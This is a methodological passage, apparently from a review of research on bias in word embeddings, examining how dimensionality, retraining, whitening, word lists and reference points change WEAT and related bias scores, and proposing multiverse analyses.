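Before training, researchers choose how many numbers, or dimensions, each vector has, usually 50 to 300. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, tested how this number affects direct bias, Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of how gendered the occupations are overall. Direct bias fell as the number of dimensions rose. It varied more with the training settings than with the text, and whether Twitter or Wikipedia looked more biased depended on the number of dimensions.

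Adding dimensions doesn't necessarily remove any stereotypes. Mirzaev and colleagues found that the cosines between randomly chosen words shrink as well. For two random directions in d dimensions, the average size of the cosine is approximately

√(2 / πd)

The expected absolute cosine between two random vectors is .11 in 50 dimensions and .046 in 300. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a direct bias of .08 with 300-dimensional vectors, so random vectors would have produced more than half that value. Direct bias is especially prone to this problem because it uses absolute values, so random positive and negative cosines don't cancel out.

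Survey accuracy changes only when the words' scores shift relative to one another, so shrinking all the scores equally doesn't affect it. Mirzaev and colleagues trained skip-gram vectors of several sizes on 23,000 Wikipedia articles and found that the ranking of professions was unstable in small models but fairly stable from 128 dimensions upward. This fits Joseph and Morgan's finding that 300-dimensional models differed less in survey accuracy than the full set of models did.

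Equal shrinkage doesn't affect WEAT's effect size either, but it can still change with the number of dimensions. In *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings*, Rai and Awekar (2023) trained CBOW vectors on Wikipedia in seven sizes, from 20 to 1,000 dimensions. Across these sizes, the career effect averaged 1.85 with a standard deviation of .04, while the race effect averaged .76 with a standard deviation of .33.

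Part of that contrast arises because a career effect of 1.85 is close to the maximum of about 1.94 and has little room to vary. But the race effect also differs between Rai and Awekar's study and that of Lauscher and Glavaš, who used the same algorithm and encyclopedia and found a race effect of −.28. The two studies' career effects differ by only .07.

Their FastText results are harder to trust. They report an average career effect of −.49, whereas Lauscher and Glavaš found 1.83 with FastText vectors from Wikipedia. The number of dimensions is unlikely to explain such a large gap, so there may be an error or an unreported difference in how one of the studies prepared the text.

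### Random starts and single documents

Training begins from random numbers, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. In *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) retrained GloVe several times and found that effect sizes had a standard deviation of .06 to .21, depending on the text and the test. *Are Word Embedding Methods Stable and Should We Care About It?* (2021) compared three runs of each algorithm and found that WEAT results were most stable for FastText and least stable for word2vec. Random starts alone probably can't explain the gap of 1.44 between GloVe and CBOW on race, although Brunet and colleagues did not test race.

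They also developed a method to estimate how much each document contributes to a bias score without retraining the model each time. The method approximates how the test words' vectors would change if the document's word counts were removed. They checked the estimates by removing groups of documents and retraining, and the predicted and actual changes correlated almost perfectly (an r² of at least .985).

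Removing the most influential 0.07 percent of articles from a *New York Times* collection reversed the association of science with men and arts with women. Removing just under 1 percent lowered the same effect in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, even though Brunet and colleagues had chosen the articles for their influence on GloVe. Many of the articles that increased the bias described the work of male scientists and engineers, including several obituaries. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only synonyms.

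Researchers are unlikely to lose exactly these articles by accident. When Brunet and colleagues removed randomly chosen groups of documents, only two of the 36 removals changed the result significantly. A newspaper archive that lacks its science section is a more realistic worry, because the missing articles would all concern the same topic.

Removing documents from the corpus changed the vectors of rare words most. This makes a test that uses rare names fragile, because a few articles can change the names' vectors and therefore the group's average.

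### Anisotropy

The shape of the vector space can distort cosine similarity. In many models, the vectors cluster around a few directions, which researchers call anisotropy. Cosine similarity then mostly reflects what all the word vectors have in common.

Suppose each vector in a model has two numbers. The first averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 4, while the second averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. Let *she* be (10, 1), *he* (10, −1), *nurse* (14, 1) and *teacher* (6, 0.5). Only the second number distinguishes *she* from *he*, but the first is so large that all the vectors point in nearly the same direction.

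| | Cosine with *she* | Cosine with *he* | Score toward *she* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *nurse*, original | .9996 | .9854 | .014 |
| *teacher*, original | .9999 | .9833 | .017 |
| *nurse*, whitened | .71 | −.71 | 1.41 |
| *teacher*, whitened | .45 | −.45 | .89 |

The original scores are small, which doesn't harm survey accuracy or WEAT's effect size, but the change in order is a problem. The second number for *nurse* is twice that for *teacher*, but *nurse* has the lower original score because the cosine divides by the vector's length, which comes almost entirely from the first number.

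### Whitening step by step

Whitening gives the vectors equal variance in every direction. A program first computes the average vector μ from a large reference sample and subtracts it from every word's vector. In the example, this subtraction turns *nurse* into (4, 1) and *teacher* into (−4, 0.5).

Next, the program computes the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how far each pair of numbers varies together. It then multiplies the centered vector by the inverse square root of this matrix:

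z = Σ^(−1/2) (w − μ)

The two numbers in the example vary independently, so whitening divides each by its standard deviation. *Nurse* becomes (1, 1), *teacher* becomes (−1, .5), and the seeds become (0, 1) and (0, −1). In real vectors the numbers vary together, so the program finds the principal components, divides by the standard deviation along each one and rotates the result back to the original axes. This version, called ZCA whitening, changes the vectors as little as possible while equalizing the variance.

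Whitening is closely related to choosing a different direction for the dimension. If m is the difference between the seed vectors, the dot product between a whitened word and the whitened difference is

(w − μ) · Σ⁻¹m

Apart from a constant shift, this equals the projection of the *original* word vector onto the direction Σ⁻¹m. Centering therefore never affects survey accuracy for formulas that keep vector lengths, such as RIPA with a single pair, and the rest of whitening only changes the direction. For cosine formulas, whitening also changes the scores by giving each word vector a new length.

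Using a better direction can sometimes improve the scores without any whitening. In *Evaluating Biased Attitude Associations of Language Models in an Intersectional Context*, Omrani Sabbaghi, Wolfe and Caliskan (2023) trained a classifier to separate pleasant from unpleasant words with the widest possible gap, then used its direction to score other words. In the top layer of the language model GPT-Neo, these scores correlated at .81 with people's ratings of pleasantness, compared with .56 for a method based on cosine similarity. The choice of formula made little difference in Joseph and Morgan's static models, but it can evidently matter a lot in a strongly anisotropic one.

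### Seventy tests before and after whitening

Ono and colleagues whitened the vectors of seven models and ran the ten original WEAT tests on each. Two models are static (the Google News vectors and 100-dimensional GloVe), three are contextual (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2), and two are contextual models with additional contrastive training, which tends to spread vectors apart. For all five contextual models, they averaged a word's final-layer vectors from up to 20 Wikipedia sentences.

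Before whitening, the average cosine between randomly chosen vectors was .06 for the Google News vectors, .19 for GloVe, .82 for BERT and .997 for GPT-2. Whitening reduced it to .04 or less in every model.

Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance and 10 gained it. Eight of the 12 losses were on race tests. The table gives average effect sizes for each of the three kinds of model, calculated from Ono and colleagues' full results.

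| | Static | Contextual | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, instruments and weapons | 1.41 → 1.17 | .23 → 1.08 | 1.28 → 1.00 |
| Race (three tests) | 1.15 → .61 | .78 → .23 | .53 → .71 |
| Gender (three tests) | 1.35 → 1.06 | .38 → .92 | .72 → .92 |
| Results that lost significance | 4 of 20 | 5 of 30 | 3 of 20 |
| Results that gained significance | 0 of 20 | 6 of 30 | 4 of 20 |

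In the static models, whitening lowered 19 of the 20 effect sizes. GloVe's first race test fell from .95 to .24, which is far more than a marginal crossing of the significance threshold. Other losses of significance came from smaller changes. One contrastive model lost significance on race when its effect fell from .50 to .32, while GloVe's second race test counts as stable despite falling further, from 1.32 to .81. The second and third race tests use the same names, so the eight losses of significance are not eight independent findings.

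For contextual models, the tests with flowers and weapons are a useful check because people agree about the right answer. In GPT-2, weapons were originally closer to pleasant words than musical instruments were, with an effect of −.87. Whitening changed the effect to 1.05, which is in the expected direction. But in the contrastive version of RoBERTa, whitening reduced the same effect from 1.47 to .15, which is probably not an improvement.

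A space's anisotropy doesn't predict very well how much whitening changes the results. The Google News vectors were the least anisotropic, yet three of their ten results lost significance. In RoBERTa, with an average cosine of .95, only one result gained or lost significance. Whitening must therefore do more than remove the crowding that the average cosine measures.

Whitening may be reducing the effect of word frequency. Valentini and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the top principal components of static vectors encode how common words are, and whitening shrinks those components. If rare African American names score as unpleasant partly because they are rare, whitening could lower the race scores by removing some of that distortion. Ono and colleagues did not test this, and the race effects of RoBERTa and its contrastive version mostly rose after whitening.

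### Better word similarity, worse agreement with ratings

Ono and colleagues support whitening with benchmarks in which people rate how similar two words are. On WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs, whitening raised GPT-2's correlation with the ratings from .26 to .62 and GloVe's from .48 to .59. The Google News vectors did slightly worse on WordSim-353 (.69 to .66) and slightly better on another benchmark, SimLex-999 (.44 to .47). For those vectors, the benchmarks therefore give little reason to prefer the whitened bias scores.

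Whitening had the opposite effect in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, where it lowered the average correlation with people's ratings on 28 scales by about 20 percent. The paper attributes this drop to whitening removing some of the variance that related judgments, such as "kind" and "good", share.

The results don't directly contradict each other because the studies measured different things. A word-similarity benchmark tests whether *nurse* is more like *doctor* than like *piano*, which depends on the whole vector, while a rating scale measures where *nurse* lies between two opposites, which depends on one direction. Whitening could improve similarity scores and still make the rating-scale results worse. The rating-scale results are more relevant to bias tests, since WEAT's race tests also place words on a scale from pleasant to unpleasant. But the rating-scale study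 used mostly general words, such as *winter* and *tornado*, and did not test names.

The studies also used different vectors. The 2025 study whitened the fixed input vectors of Gemma 3 and other recent language models. Ono and colleagues' largest improvements came from the final layers of older models, where each vector also depends on the sentence. Their improvements were smaller and less consistent with static vectors, which are more similar to the input vectors in the 2025 study.

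A simple correction can recover information hidden in a model's final layer. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *VAST*, found that eight of the 768 numbers in GPT-2's top-layer vectors accounted for more than 80 percent of a vector's length. They subtracted the average vector and removed the top eight principal components, which appear to help the model predict the next word. The correlation with pleasantness ratings then rose from .32 to .76. Most of the 399 rated words were very pleasant or very unpleasant, which makes high correlations easier to get, but this applies equally before and after the correction.

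The correction also made eight of the ten WEAT results more stereotypical, so at least one of the three race effects rose. In Ono and colleagues' study, whitening lowered all three race effects in the same layer of the same model. The two studies placed the words in different sentences, which may explain part of the disagreement. Wolfe and Caliskan caution that effects involving names depend on how many components they remove. Better agreement with ratings of ordinary words therefore does not guarantee that a race score for names is correct.

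The details of whitening also matter. Ono and colleagues estimated the covariance for static models from a sample of the vocabulary, in which a rare word counts as much as a common one. *Zipfian Whitening* (2024) instead weights each word by its frequency. In one comparison on sentence-level tasks, this raised the score from 52.21 to 66.92. Ono and colleagues also added 0.001 to every variance to avoid dividing by numbers close to zero, but did not test other values.

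*Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs* (2024) reports that whitening raised the evenness score of Llama 2's vectors from nearly the worst possible to nearly the best, but that such gains do not necessarily improve performance. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) likewise concludes that the best degree of evenness may depend on the task.

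### A test that could settle the question

A researcher could test this directly with Joseph and Morgan's public data by whitening the vectors of their twelve models, keeping the identity terms, seed words and formulas the same, and recalculating survey accuracy for all seventeen dimensions. Any change in accuracy would then come from whitening alone. Repeating the analysis with different reference samples and weightings would show how much the result depends on those choices.

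Whitening may lower the correlation by removing the part of a "strength" score that reflects goodness, so a lower correlation alone is not evidence against whitening. The test should therefore include partial correlations that control for the other dimensions. If these also fall, whitening is removing information about the dimension itself.

The survey doesn't cover the names in WEAT's race tests, so these need separate evidence. One option is to collect ratings of how pleasant people find each name and compare them with the scores before and after whitening. Another is to train vectors on Valentini and colleagues' shuffled Wikipedia, in which no word has any real associations. If whitening removes distortions due to frequency, rare and common words should both score close to zero on this corpus. Failing this test would show that the distortion remains, but passing it would not be enough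 to show that whitening works, because meaningless vectors would pass too.

### Preparing the vectors as part of "how"

Joseph and Morgan compared twelve ready-made static models without whitening them, and the choice of model changed survey accuracy by up to .35. Whitening would add another "how" decision, but its effect on their results is unknown. In the 2025 study, a loss of 20 percent would lower a correlation of .3 by .06 and a correlation of .7 by .14. Both drops are much smaller than the .4 difference between the best and worst scales, so the dimension still matters more in that study.

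In GPT-2's final layer, by contrast, removing a few components raised the correlation with ratings by .44. That is as large as the gap between the best and worst scales in the 2025 study, so the claim that "what" matters more than "how" doesn't hold in general for such vectors. The claim is easier to defend for static vectors and survey accuracy. But even with static vectors, changing the algorithm or whitening the vectors can determine whether a WEAT test detects racial bias, while the association between gender and careers usually remains after either change.

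## Comparing bias results across studies

Two studies using WEAT can report the same gender bias, d = 1.99, even if the associations they found differ greatly in strength. Suppose one embedding model gives *engineer* and *pilot* association scores of .6 and .5, and *nurse* and *receptionist* scores of −.5 and −.6, where positive means closer to *he*. The two group averages differ by 1.1 and the standard deviation of the four scores, dividing by the number of words, is .552, so d is 1.1/.552 = 1.99. In a second model, every score is a tenth as large. The difference and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so d is still 1.99.

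Changing the words in one group, on the other hand, can change d a great deal. Each row of this table compares *engineer* and *pilot* with two other words:

| Model | Other two words | Their scores | Difference of averages | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | *nurse*, *receptionist* | −.5, −.6 | 1.10 | 1.99 |
| Second | *nurse*, *receptionist* | −.05, −.06 | .11 | 1.99 |
| First | *surgeon*, *receptionist* | .4, −.6 | .65 | 1.35 |
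| First | *surgeon*, *journalist* | .4, .3 | .20 | 1.79 |

The last two rows come out in opposite orders, depending on whether we look at the difference of averages or at d. With Δ for that difference and s² for the average variance within the groups, the effect size for two groups of equal size is

d = Δ / √(s² + Δ²/4)

The scores for *surgeon* and *receptionist* are far apart, which increases the variance, s², and lowers the effect size, d. The effect size therefore measures how cleanly two lists separate, and a reader also needs the difference in means, Δ, to know how strong the associations are.

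### Two embedding models

To compare two models, a researcher has to use the same identity terms, seed words and formula for both, and drop any word missing from either. The version of the standard deviation also has to be the same, which matters most for short lists. Even then, Δ depends on how large cosines generally are in each model. One solution is to divide Δ by the standard deviation of the scores of many common words in the same model, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used for professions.

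Kitahara and Yamaguchi met most of these conditions when they compared job advertisements in two embedding models. They used the full text of 20 advertisements with "agentic" language about competition and achievement and 20 with "communal" language about cooperation. For the job titles, d was 1.42 in a Gemma model and 1.45 in a Qwen model. These values are comparable because both models were tested with the same titles and gender words.

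Neither number can be compared with the 1.81 that Caliskan and colleagues found for names and careers, or with a result for real advertisements. A language model drafted the texts around a list of theme words, and one of the researchers checked that no advertisement contained words from the opposite theme. This probably made the texts within each group unusually alike. If real titles varied twice as much within each group but the difference between the averages stayed the same, the formula above would give a d of .90 instead of 1.42.

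The effect sizes also didn't predict which part of an advertisement affected the ratings of candidates. In the Gemma model, the effect size d was larger for titles (1.42) than for full descriptions (1.01). But when Kitahara and Yamaguchi showed their recruiter models only the descriptions, female candidates scored 0.69 points lower for agentic jobs than for communal ones. The difference was not significant when they showed only the titles. This mismatch may be because the recruiter models were not the embedding models.

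Kitahara and Yamaguchi also write that because d is a relative measure, communal advertisements must lie closer to the female words than to the male ones. That doesn't follow, since d is 1.79 in the last row of the table above even though all four words are closer to *he*. Only the scores of the individual advertisements, which they plot, can show whether the communal ones are closer to the female words.

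### Two periods or corpora

Comparing bias between two bodies of text requires the same words and training settings, similar amounts of text, and words that refer to much the same people in both. *Librarian* does not meet the last condition in the tests in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*. It leans female in the Google News and GloVe vectors but male in Wikipedia, where most of the librarians mentioned are heads of great libraries, a post that men usually held.

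The Japanese study by Sakai and colleagues used the same word lists, algorithm and vector size for every year from 1900 to 1998. It reports the average association score of a list, such as 85 words for the home, rather than the effect size d. The scores can therefore be compared between years, and their sign shows which gender the words leaned toward. The home words leaned female, and the work and politics words mostly leaned male. The scores can't be compared with any effect size, or with an average score from American books, which would involve different seed words and another language.

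Using the same words for every year leaves out new and obsolete jobs, so the series can't show how the vocabulary of work changed. Sakai and colleagues, for example, used only words that had a vector in every yearly model, which left 551 of the 837 work words in their dictionary.

The amount of text fell sharply in 1945 and again from about 1970, and the models for years with more text agreed better with people's judgments of word similarity. This difference alone could make an average of raw cosines drift, and the measured changes are small. By the fitted trends, the score for work fell by about .0075 before 1945 and rose by about .008 afterwards.

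The mix of male and female authors also changed. Judging by their names, about 92 percent of book authors were men in 1944, compared with 66 percent in 1998. If women write about work differently from men, this change could explain part of the postwar rise even if neither group's views changed.

The check against the census supports comparisons between occupations better than comparisons between years. The correlation of .364 comes from pooling data on 18 occupations, with up to nine census years each. When Sakai and colleagues looked at each occupation separately, they found no significant correlations, though with at most nine data points each, only a strong correlation was likely to be significant.

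### Two social groups

Asking whether a text is more biased about caste than about gender is harder, because the two tests need different words. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, describe a collection of machine-written text in ten Indian languages, intended for training language models. To check it for stereotypes, they trained FastText vectors on the Hindi text and ran WEAT on five dimensions. These are their results for text in the style of a textbook:

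| Dimension | Words compared | Seed words | d | WEAT score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | career, family | male, female | 1.17 | .39 |
| Caste | marginalized, upper | unpleasant, pleasant | .73 | .59 |
| Race | dark, fair | negative, positive | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Region | marginalized, dominant | discriminatory, prestigious | .19 | .13 |
| Religion | Islam, Hindu | negative, positive | 1.30 | 1.01 |

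Gender bias is much larger than caste bias by effect size, but smaller by WEAT score. The WEAT score is probably WEAT's test statistic, which adds up the words' association scores instead of averaging them. If it were the difference of averages, dividing it by the effect size d would give standard deviations of .33 to .81, far above the .053 that Zhang and colleagues found for common words in the Google News vectors. A total also grows with the number of words, but that matters little here because each list has 18 to 20.

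The gender test also has a different design. Its seed words name the groups, and it compares words about careers and families. The other four tests compare words that name the groups, using seeds that express approval or disapproval. Swapping the two roles can change d even when the total stays the same, so a fairer comparison would at least arrange all five tests the same way. The tests would still measure different things, since one is about social roles and the others are about dislike or low status.

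Comparing results for one dimension across styles of text makes more sense, because the word lists and the algorithm are the same. The effect size for religion was 1.30 in textbook style and 1.73 in the style of wikiHow, a how-to website. But the WEAT scores were 1.01 and 0.91, so even here, which style is more biased depends on the measure we use.

### Before and after debiasing

Debiasing studies are the easiest to control, because the researcher can change one thing and keep everything else the same. But they often don't measure how much the result would have changed without the debiasing.

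Manoj and colleagues tried to reduce religious bias in the textbook-style text. For each Islamic or Hindu word, they replaced about 20 stereotypical passages with passages that reversed the stereotype, then retrained the vectors. The effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29 and the WEAT score from 1.11 to 1.03. Elsewhere they report effect sizes of 1.30 and 1.14 for religion in text of the same style, presumably from other samples. The three effect sizes for unaltered text therefore span .20, four times the drop of .05 after the intervention. The intervention may well have worked, but they would have to retrain several times on both versions of the text to show it.

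Manoj and colleagues also compared the generated text with the web pages that the language models had worked from. All three biases they list were lower in the generated text, but for race only the effect size fell noticeably, from 1.46 to 1.29, while the WEAT score went from .79 to .77. The generated documents were on average more than twice as long as their sources, so unless the researchers used equal amounts of text, the two sets of vectors come from different quantities.

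Joseph and Morgan's test of debiased vectors suggests that a debiasing study also needs identity terms beyond the usual occupations and a measure that the debiasing method was not designed to reduce.

### What would count as no bias

Most studies treat an association score of zero as the absence of bias without saying so. In *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang argue that bias is always relative to some reference, which researchers should state. Their framework, DivDist, has three steps:

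1. Measure how strongly a concept is associated with each of k groups, which gives the numbers a₁ to aₖ. For word vectors, each is the cosine between the concept's average vector and the group's.
2. Divide each number by their sum, which gives a list of shares p.
3. Compute the distance between p and a list of reference shares p₀, by default the sum of the absolute differences.

Suppose *nurse* has a cosine of .30 with words for women and .20 with words for men. The shares are .6 and .4, and the result depends on the reference:

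| Reference | Shares for women and men | Distance | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal association | .50, .50 | .2 | toward women |
| A workforce in which 90 percent of nurses are women | .90, .10 | .6 | toward men |
| A training text with slightly more female contexts | .55, .45 | .1 | toward women |

Two studies using the same vectors could therefore report opposite results, one that *nurse* is biased toward women and the other that it is biased toward men, even if neither contains an error. The framework also works for more than two groups, without treating any one of them as the standard of comparison.

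The shares in the second row of the table are computed from cosines, however, so a share of .6 is not a percentage of people, and vectors trained on a perfectly representative text might not give .9. Cosines can also be negative, and then the shares stop making sense. For example, cosines of .02 and −.01 become shares of 2 and −1.

Bommasani and Liang show that, with an equal reference, their measure reduces to the older difference of two associations "up to scaling". But the scaling divides the difference by the sum a₁ + a₂, which varies by word, so the two measures can rank words differently. For example, a word with cosines of .60 and .45 has a larger difference than *nurse* (.15 against .10) but a smaller distance (.14 against .20).

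Bommasani and Liang tested their measure by scoring 104 professions with several formulas, using the same word lists for each, and comparing the results with the 2010 census. Their measure had a rank correlation of .42 with the census, lower than the older formulas from Caliskan and colleagues (.51) and Garg and colleagues (.55, using a difference of distances). Their measure did best at tracking average gender bias over ten decades (.83, against .71 and .13), though that test had only ten data points.

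The two measures that use a principal component, Bolukbasi and colleagues' and RIPA, had correlations of only about .05 with the 2010 census. Bommasani and Liang suspect that the first component is unreliable for such fine distinctions. The formula mattered much more here than in Joseph and Morgan's study, but the two results are not directly comparable because Joseph and Morgan used people's beliefs as the standard instead of census figures.

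Bommasani and Liang then applied their measure to eight sets of debiased vectors. In all eight cases, the debiasing method had lowered the measure it targeted. On their own measure, bias fell in one case, stayed the same in one and rose in six. These results are weaker evidence than they appear that the verdict on debiasing depends on the measure, because six of the eight cases targeted the same questionable measure, by Manzini and colleagues. Bommasani and Liang show that this measure adds a word's similarity to *man* and its similarity to *woman* instead of subtracting one from the other, so lowering it need not reduce bias. Of the other two cases, one improved on both measures and one only on the one it targeted.

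### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to publish the score of every word, together with the word lists and the reference for "no bias". Readers can then recalculate Δ and d, or leave out words such as *mother* and see how the results change. Copyright can prevent full publication. Sakai and colleagues took most of their words from a licensed dictionary, so they could print only a few examples and had to identify the rest by row number. Scores for single words are also noisy, and readers may overinterpret them.

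Results would be easier to compare if studies shared a list of identity terms. But a list that suits American English in 2020 leaves out caste, and half of its terms may not appear in a text from 1900. Developers could also remove the bias from the words on a well-known list and leave it in others.

Resampling the word lists shows how much a result depends on a few words. For each year, Sakai and colleagues drew new lists from their original ones 1,000 times, allowing repeats, and recalculated the average score. They report that the intervals are too narrow to see in their plots, which is surprising for politics, because its list has only 35 words. If the scores of those words had a standard deviation of .03, the interval would extend about .01 either side of the average, almost as much as the whole prewar decline of .012. Perhaps the intervals describe the average of the 1,000 resamples,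 which gets more precise as the number of resamples increases.

To measure a trend, it would be better to draw one list of words, use it for every year, and then repeat with another list. Lasting differences between words would then cancel out, and the interval would show how consistently the words moved together.

Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that resampling can't show what would happen with words that were never on the list. They tested this once by adding five gendered words, including those for *housewife* and *husband*, to the home list. The average score rose only from .0068 to .0077, and the trend hardly changed. Bommasani and Liang tested their measure by cutting each list of group words to three or five words. For static vectors, the results correlated at about .9 with those from the full lists, but this test, like resampling, used only words from the original lists.

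Surveying people about the same terms is the most direct check, and the most expensive. Joseph and Morgan needed 247 respondents for 57 terms, and researchers cannot survey readers from 1920. A researcher can also use a survey to put two models on one scale, by fitting a line for each model that converts its scores into survey units. This removes differences in the general size of cosines, but it would also remove a real difference in how strongly the two models reflect a stereotype.

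### Running every reasonable combination

A multiverse analysis repeats a study with all reasonable combinations of choices and reports the whole range of results. The researcher lists the decisions, finds defensible alternatives for each, removes combinations that make no sense and runs the rest. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, did this for three published studies in social science:

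| Original finding | Combinations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it | 144 | Every estimate was positive, and about two thirds were larger than the original |
| Children who are similarly helpful and kind tend to be friends | 324 | Only 47 supported the finding |
| Politicians from left-leaning parties use more language about community | 960 | Mostly the same direction, but the size depended on the program that classified the text |

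In the analysis of the children, the researcher's choice of similarity measure affected the result most. The finding held in 41 of 162 combinations when the measure was the absolute difference between two children's scores, but in only 6 when it was the squared difference. The analyses also revealed failures that published papers rarely mention. For example, one language model failed to classify more than half of the politicians' sentences in every run.

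None of the three studies measures bias in word embeddings. The last comes closest, because it also turns text into numbers before testing anything.

A multiverse analysis, which repeats the measurement under every combination of reasonable choices, would take little computing with ready-made word vectors. Four models, three seed lists, three formulas and the choice of whether to whiten the vectors make 72 combinations. Retraining the models would cost more. Ten random starts for each of the four models would require 40 training runs, and each change to the training text would add more.

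Choosing the alternatives is the difficult part. Linde and colleagues warn that nearly identical options make a result look more robust than it is. The association score and the cosine with the mean difference are such a pair, since they always give the same d. Poor options make a result look less robust than it is. They cite criticism that a study with 3.6 billion combinations, most of them inferior, exaggerated the uncertainty of its results. They recommend a small set of important choices, fixed in advance and preferably reviewed by outside experts.

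They also distinguish alternatives that answer the same question equally well from those that change the question. Two lists of gendered pronouns belong in the same analysis, but pronouns and the pair *mother* and *father* may not if they define different dimensions. Occupations and personality traits need separate analyses, as do d and Δ.

Joseph and Morgan's comparison of twelve models and seven formulas resembles a multiverse analysis in which the outcome is how accurately the embeddings match survey responses. Their public data and code could be a starting point for measuring how much the size of a bias depends on the same choices.
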